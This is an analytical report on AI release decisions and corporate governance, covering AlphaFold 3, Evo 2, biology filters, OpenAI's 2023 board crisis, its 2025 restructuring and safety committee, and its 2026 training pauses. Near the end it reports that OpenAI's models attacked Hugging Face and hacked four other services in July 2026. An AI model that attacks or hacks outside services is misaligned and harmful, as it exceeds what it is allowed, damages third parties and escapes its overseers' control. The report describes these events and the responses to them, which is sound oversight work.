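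DeepMind said that offering access to AlphaFold 3 through a website struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting its business interests, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news report reproduced by Human Progress. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief seemed to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for withholding the code, but an opinion piece in Undark reported finding no explicit statement from DeepMind to that effect.

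The protest partly worked. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told fellow researchers that the licence ruled out commercial use and that they would have to apply for the weights and wait two or three days. Only academics could get the weights. DeepMind therefore satisfied most of the scientific demand without giving the model to Isomorphic's competitors.

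Commercial motives favored restricting access in this case, while scientific ones favored widening it, and the commercial motive explains the restriction better than safety does. The case is also relevant to whether governance matters, because outside scientists changed the company's release decision without any change in its ownership or leadership.

The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, and the chipmaker NVIDIA went much further towards openness when they released Evo 2 in 2025. The model learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and can generate new genetic sequences much as a chatbot generates text. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced that the team was sharing the model's weights, code and training data.

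Since nobody can recall published weights, Evo 2's developers built their main safeguard into the training. According to NVIDIA's description of the model, they left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. A model that was not trained on such genomes should be bad at designing new ones, whoever runs it. But a skilled user could download Evo 2 and train it further on virus genomes from public databases. The omission also makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses to stop them.

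In this case, the nonprofit and NVIDIA both had reasons to favor wide access. A nonprofit gains when its model is widely used, and NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on. Neither had a drug business to protect, and the missing data did them little harm.

### Biologists, novices and safeguards

Chatbot makers face a harder version of the problem because they cannot easily leave biology out of a general-purpose model. They use filters instead. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about growing a virus, and a filter that checks only the question must either block both or let both through.

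Vetting can let a company widen access for legitimate researchers without widening it for everyone. OpenAI already checks customers before giving them its cybersecurity models, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners. A company could likewise loosen its biology filters for a laboratory whose staff and security it had checked. Making a model cheaper does not remove those filters. OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, but a free account is of limited use to virologists if the model refuses to answer the questions their research depends on.

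How strict the filters should be for everyone else depends on how much a chatbot can help someone without training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

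The main test was whether people could complete three tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 without it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

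The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

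So few participants completed the three tasks that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants also had a supplied laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly, so the results do not show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

The trial does not show how much current models help. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of more capable models, and the participants had no specialised biology tools that check sequences or automate experiments. The researchers warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also suggested that experts may get more out of a model because they can spot its mistakes. That would strengthen the case for giving vetted scientists better access, but a trained attacker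 would also gain more than the novices did.

### Publishing discoveries without the model

In mathematics, OpenAI has tested whether a company can share a model's discoveries without releasing the model. It began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September it claimed solutions to more than 100 long-standing problems and was still working out how to deploy such abilities more widely, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts to the public, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but nobody outside the company could use the model.

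OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and the resulting manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the proofs hold up, mathematicians have gained a great deal of new knowledge without the risks of a public release. That would be the best available counterexample to the claim that restricting access must hold back science.

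It is only a partial answer, because many proofs take a long time to check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others the next day, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Many of the proofs came in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, but a Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. Anders Hansen of Cambridge University and his colleagues found such a mismatch in an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. Hansen thought the Lean version was probably still right, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

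Researchers can't check some claims about a model without access to it. A mathematician can verify a proof by reading it, but not how much help the model needed to find it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

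Because OpenAI kept the model to itself, it also decided which problems to attempt and when to release the answers. In late October, the company said it had a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called the October release itself a use of power and urged researchers to stop working with OpenAI, in a statement that the mathematician Terence Tao shared.

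Meta, by contrast, said that mathematicians had used its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window to help write six papers that solved five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Access to the model lets mathematicians pursue their own questions.

Results shared without access to the model are less useful in biology, where a promising idea still needs experiments. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents had searched genetic data for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. But Anthropic had not established what the enzyme system did, and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called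 the results preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings, but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. There is no established evidence that his work influenced the result, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

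The dispute weakens the argument that wider access will lead to cures, even if Anthropic is right about its training data. Mestre says his team had made the central finding more than a year earlier. If so, Claude's search saved only the time until the Copenhagen team published, which is worth much less than the finding itself. The dispute also gives scientists a new reason to hesitate before using a closed model, since its owner may compete with them and they cannot inspect what it does with their unpublished work.

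Anthropic has commercial as well as scientific reasons to widen access. It launched a version of Claude for the life sciences in October 2025, when drug companies including Sanofi and AbbVie were already using Claude (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). A striking discovery advertises that product, and this one came shortly before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its scientists may sincerely believe what they say about curing disease, but investors would want them to say it whether or not they believed it.

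### Release decisions under a mission to benefit humanity

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to benefiting humanity. Wanting AI to do as much good as possible can be a reason both to move quickly and to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promises rapid progress against disease, and the company also argues that the industry should slow down together.

Two directors who share that mission could vote differently on the medical model described earlier, where waiting three months would mean 25,000 deaths. If one thinks an immediate release would add a one in 10,000 chance of the pandemic, her expected loss from release is 2,500 lives, so she votes to release. If the other puts the added chance at one in 100, his expected loss is 250,000 lives, so he votes to wait. Both votes are consistent with the mission. They can't settle the disagreement with the available evidence,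 because a careful trial with 153 people was too imprecise to distinguish between AI having no effect on a novice's chances and AI doubling them.

They might still disagree even if they had the same numbers. One director may refuse to risk an irreversible disaster even when the average outcome looks better, while the other may feel that patients dying now have the stronger claim. A mission to benefit humanity does not determine which of them is right.

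A director who owns shares in the company may also prefer the lower estimate of risk, and sincerely defend it by pointing to possible cures. A mission clause does rule out some decisions, such as releasing a model that the directors themselves expect to do more harm than good. In most real cases the directors will be less sure, and the decision will depend on whose judgement prevails and who can replace the directors.

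## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They did not answer to shareholders and had the legal right to dismiss him. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats.

### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

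OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter, which commits it to AI that benefits everyone, took priority over their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 but had no seat on its board, according to Confino's *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023). The profit cap did little to reduce Microsoft's interest in growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) points out that a cap of a hundred times $13 billion is $1.3 trillion.

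*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an essay from a Columbia law blog, observes that the directors' duty to the charity's purposes gave them wide discretion, and that protecting the mission depended on how they used it. Altman presented their power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he said in a June 2023 interview quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023).

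Microsoft had power over OpenAI mainly because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's servers. Altman had told an interviewer that losing them would effectively halt the company's work.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three owned no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders needed one insider to form a majority.

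### Disputes over releases

Much of the public evidence about what led to the dismissal comes from Musk v. OpenAI, a federal trial in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whose account of 2023 is right.

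Toner testified at the trial that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off an industry-wide race, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion within months. Directors of an ordinary company might not expect to hear about every product in advance, but Toner was responsible for putting OpenAI's mission before profit, and she had no say in the release that did most to make it a commercial company.

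Two other disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the panel had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she worried people would get used to skipping the process before the models became dangerous.

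Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023, made a more serious allegation. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the panel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true, she answered "no" under oath, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, contending that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if this was true, no nonprofit board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and that his opinion rested on facts Molo still had to prove.

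Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI probably took safety more seriously than xAI, but that does not address what happened in 2023. OpenAI's main reply is that a law firm's 2024 review found that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal.

The directors who testified partly agree. Toner said "no one single cause" led to the decision, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She described a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to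 Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The directors had come to doubt what Altman told them, and McCauley said they were worried because the stakes for safety were about to get much higher. None of these accounts involves a model that the directors tried to hold back.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a minute's notice of the announcement. By the evening three more people had left, including the director of research, according to a report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

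Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*). McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft prepared for OpenAI's possible collapse. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had done the legal work to set up a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, according to The American Bazaar.

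By Sunday Altman was negotiating and had set the board a deadline. Murati wanted to bring him and Brockman back in different roles, but the directors refused to reverse their decision. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* quotes their statement, which again blamed Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency. Late that night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising the models. Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* reports that Nadella responded at three o'clock on Monday morning, saying Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI team.

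On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Sutskever signed it too. Nadella said Microsoft would welcome anyone who wanted to leave, and that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance.

On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman returned to the board the following March.

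### Why the board gave way

Investors had no legal way to force the directors out. But the directors controlled a company that could do very little without its researchers, Microsoft's servers and new investment, and they could not compel anyone to supply these.

The threat to resign did the most immediate damage, but the letter is poor evidence that 700 people wanted faster releases, because some signed for reasons other than support for Altman. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to matter even less, according to a trial report on SarkariForms. Sutskever said he had wanted to save the company from destruction. Murati, who did not trust Altman either, supported his return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies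 Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Someone who resigns alone risks their income and may achieve nothing, but the offer let employees threaten to leave together at little risk. Nadella's motives were commercial. He told the court he had worried that Altman or his team would join a rival such as Google or start a competitor, according to a report relayed by Redmond Magazine (2026).

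Microsoft's offer also weakened the directors' reasons for holding out. If the staff had moved, they would have built much the same models inside an ordinary corporation, with no charity in control. Directors who cared only about the mission could sensibly prefer having Altman at OpenAI, under some supervision, to having him at Microsoft, where they could not supervise him at all, so caring more about safety made it harder for them to refuse to reinstate him.

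Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous sale. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering writing the shares down to zero. This gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back, but it is unclear from their signatures how many acted on it.

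The board made this worse by explaining little. Nadella testified that the directors never gave him a reason, and he called their conduct "amateur city", according to The American Bazaar. Employees who had heard only that Altman was "not consistently candid" had little reason to risk their jobs and savings to support the board.

The directors did have evidence. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports Toner's testimony that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the decision. It also reports that Murati was in touch with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting his removal. Publishing the documents might have exposed two executives who still had to work at OpenAI. Once both backed Altman's return, the board had lost the people best placed to explain why it had dismissed him.

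Microsoft could also have withheld computing power, which Confino describes as its biggest trump card, but there is no sign that it threatened to. Nadella said he planned to keep working with OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's staff were ready to leave, so he had no need to make that threat.

### The amoral drift thesis

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way public companies shed their social commitments over time. In their explanation, shareholders care about the harm a company does, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

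Suppose a company could earn more by polluting, and a bidder who plans to do so offers $10 a share above the market price. One shareholder would give up $30 a share to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But thousands of others are deciding too, and the chance that her choice determines the outcome may be one in 10,000. If she feels responsible only in proportion to that chance, she counts the pollution as a loss of 0.3 cents a share and takes the $10. When enough shareholders reason this way, they sell a clean company to a polluter although most of them would rather not. Managers who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and start polluting before one arrives. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

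Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could protect a company's social goal by writing it into the charter, giving some shares extra votes, or putting an entrenched board in control, like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had such a board. No bidder could buy the company against the board's wishes, so the takeover mechanism cannot explain why the board gave way.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the theory to cover this case. Its central idea is the "superstakeholder", an employee or supplier who provides something a company can't replace and also holds a large stake in its future profits. An unhappy superstakeholder can stop work, while an ordinary shareholder can sell or complain. By this account, OpenAI protected its board against shareholders, who had almost no power anyway, and then gave shares or profit rights to the people who could bring the company down.

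The chapter presents its account of November 2023 as speculation, but testimony from 2026 fits much of it, especially on how quickly Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff. The account fits less well with the testimony of Campbell, Murati and Sutskever, who all said they had acted to hold the company together. Their testimony suggests that the threat of collapse could have been enough to make employees overrule the board, even if they had no interest in profit.

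The remedy is also hard to apply, because a young company with no shares to offer can't match the pay at large ones. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers used the depositions of McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had believed it needed massive outside investment. If even the people who distrusted Altman believed this, the company could not easily have avoided depending on investors.

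Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, had applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI within weeks of the crisis. Board Agenda reported the five lessons he drew from it:

- A company that is serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors.
- Even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive, and nobody has yet designed one that reliably does.
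- Directors need more than independence. They also need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions.
- Companies should try to make safety profitable.
- Boards need "cognitive distance", meaning members who see the risks differently from the developers.

The first lesson fits the events best, since Altman kept the loyalty of investors and most staff after losing his job. The last is harder to support. Tallarita thought the old board might have had too many AI experts, but knowing less about AI would not have helped the directors keep the staff or satisfy Microsoft. He concluded that governments would have to take over control of catastrophic risks. Toner and McCauley later reached a similar view, writing in an article quoted by Time that self-regulation is unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives".

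### Poor execution as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. The main support for this is a review of the dismissal that the law firm WilmerHale carried out for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary published by OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its discretion but rushed the decision, did not warn important partners, and did not conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

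The new directors had chosen the law firm and had good reason to want the matter closed. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI released only a summary of the investigation, which Zvi Mowshowitz called "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16*. Toner and McCauley responded to the findings by repeating what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

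Toner's testimony and Shear's statement come from different sides, but both support the most important finding, that no single unsafe release caused the dismissal. The finding about the pace of development is less certain, because the New York Times reported at the time that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing technology to market too quickly.

If Murati's account is right, the dispute over candour was partly about whether a model had been through its safety review. Directors who cannot rely on what they are told about safety reviews cannot judge whether a release is safe. The directors could therefore have been acting to protect safety even though they had no particular dangerous model in mind.

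The directors could have improved their chances by asking Murati, before acting, to support them publicly, and by giving staff two or three concrete examples of what Altman had done. Warning Microsoft would have been riskier, because it would have given Nadella more time to organise resistance.

If a fuller explanation had persuaded half of the 700 signatories to stay, OpenAI would still have lost 350 people, nearly half its staff, and the directors would have had to raise more money from investors they had just angered. The company might have survived that, so poor execution probably affected the outcome. But a board that needs almost everyone's cooperation has very little room for mistakes. An ordinary board can also mishandle a dismissal, but it usually starts with the support of the main investors.

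That comparison also shows that the nonprofit's control changed the initial decision about Altman, although it could not make his dismissal last. Investors were campaigning for his return within two days, so a board under their control would probably never have dismissed him.

Campbell had watched OpenAI turn towards products over several years, so the trend may well have started before the crisis and continued whoever won it. This makes the company's later conduct weaker evidence that the crisis caused a drift away from safety. Campbell was concerned that the new directors had less experience with safety than the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both its teams working on long-term safety, and Jan Leike, who left that May, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had more to do.

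### The power to stop a release

Dismissing a chief executive is much more drastic than delaying a model. If the board had told Altman to hold back GPT-4 Turbo for three months, employees would have kept their leader and probably their share sale, and 700 of them would have been very unlikely to resign. The board's failure in November 2023 therefore doesn't prove that it was powerless over releases. But Altman could have threatened to leave if the directors overruled him, and after that week every director knew how many people might follow.

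Under OpenAI's charter, the board's formal powers even extended to halting the company's work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that its writer had once asked Toner whether she would really use that power, and she had demurred. The directors did not try to use it in 2023.

The directors had to know about a release before they could stop it. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Part-time directors learn about a company mainly from the executives they supervise, so a chief executive who controls that information can release a model before anyone on the board has a reason to object. The structure kept investors from choosing the directors, but it didn't give the directors a source of information that Altman couldn't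 influence.

After the review, the new board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It lets directors hear about a skipped safety review from someone other than the chief executive, though employees who own shares still have a financial reason to keep quiet.

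## OpenAI under its foundation since 2025

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company, which still needed enormous sums from investors. The funding that Ebrahim describes, raised in late 2024, would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional corporate form.

### The restructuring

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the stock. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued that stake at $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and freed OpenAI to list its shares and make deals with new partners, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*.

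Investors did not get control of the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting to the plan. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, calls the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

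The foundation's stake gives it a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would have almost $20 billion less for causes such as curing diseases. A conscientious director would take that loss seriously, even without losing any money personally. But a temporary fall would do little harm, because the foundation planned to spend only about $1 billion in its first year of large grants.

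### The memorandum with California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the terms that matter for model releases. The foundation holds "Class N" shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue other shares that can vote for directors. The foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, or a cut in its own rights.

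The memorandum's rule on directors' duties is its largest departure from the terms of an ordinary PBC. Delaware's statute does not rank the interests that directors must balance, but under the memorandum, OpenAI's certificate must require the company's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On these issues, directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests, which should include the value of the foundation's own stake.

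A director who votes to hold back a profitable model therefore has a strong defense if a stockholder sues. The rule does less to stop a director who wants to release one. That director can argue that revenue serves the mission, because OpenAI needs it to stay at the frontier and has to stay there to make AI go well.

OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so it is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. The rule surely covers releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. But if OpenAI halved the price of such a model, its directors could treat the cut as an ordinary business matter and weigh profit, even though it would let many more people use the model.

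The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models. The memorandum provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

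These powers appear to go further than OpenAI's safety framework, under which a release goes ahead unless someone intervenes. OpenAI has not published the contract, so it is unclear whether the committee must consent to a release in advance or can only veto it. If consent is required, OpenAI has to wait for the committee to review a model before releasing it. With only a veto, the committee's part-time directors can stop only the releases they notice in time.

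The memorandum also addresses directors' dependence on Altman for information, which the 2023 crisis exposed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive whatever its directors receive, including information about safety. But this clause gives him no right to information that executives withhold from that board.

The foundation's board has the power to demand expert staff who could gather information for the committee. The company must provide the foundation with the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation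 a "grantmaking organization".

California's attorney general can sue OpenAI in San Francisco for breaching the memorandum. Other people have no such right under it, although they can complain to the attorney general. They may also learn something from the annual report OpenAI must publish on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to say when the committee had delayed models, and why.

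### Two boards with mostly the same members

The foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year.

The attorneys general had required a little more separation between the two boards than OpenAI started with. California's memorandum says that within a year of the restructuring, at least one foundation director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states the same minimum as two directors, including the chair.

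OpenAI met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. He also joined the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI over the next year, and a 15% risk over three years. He called these figures subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

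Christiano will probably speak up on the committee, but its two directors who sit only on the foundation's board are far from a majority of that board. If a simple majority decides, they would need the votes of at least four colleagues who also sit on the company's board to remove a member of the company's board. Those colleagues would also take part in any decision to give up the Class N shares, which the memorandum leaves to the foundation's board.

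Directors' business ties add to the problem. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI advertises as customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. None of this proves that a director put money before the mission. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board can satisfy a narrow definition of independence. The memorandum also lets the company's board decide whether a tie compromises a director's judgement.

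In 2023, Toner and her colleagues knew too little about what the company was doing. Directors who sit on both boards should know more, because they attend the company's meetings. A release is less likely to surprise them, but they may have approved the plan for it before they review it for the foundation.

### Musk's suit and the committee's two delays

In May 2026, the court dismissed Musk's suit because it was filed too late. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity or whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and the restructuring stayed in place. The attorneys general had made a separate agreement with OpenAI, and by its terms the memorandum does not determine anyone's rights in other cases.

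The trial produced the most direct evidence that the SSC has affected releases. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

His testimony is strong evidence that OpenAI waited for the committee at least twice. He gave it under oath, and the committee was using a power that investors could not take away by replacing its members. The testimony is weaker evidence that the committee changed much. The public does not know which models were delayed or for how long, and OpenAI was defending its structure in court, so it had reason to show that the committee worked. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays they could easily accept.

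The restructuring may not deserve credit for these delays either. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers in September 2024, so the committee could have used them before the restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general mainly preserved this existing check, which OpenAI might otherwise have weakened when unlimited profits became easier for investors to earn.

### Pauses and releases in 2026

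The new structure faced much harder decisions after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

| Decision | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pause work on Astra that lacked strong enough security | August | Work resumed as OpenAI moved it to safer systems |
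| Pause some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The largest planned run started again on 28 August |
| Release Astra with its strongest cyber functions limited | From 3 September | OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers on 5 November |
| Pause training of the most capable models again | 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without live internet access |
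| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Delay the stock market listing | Under consideration by June | OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 |

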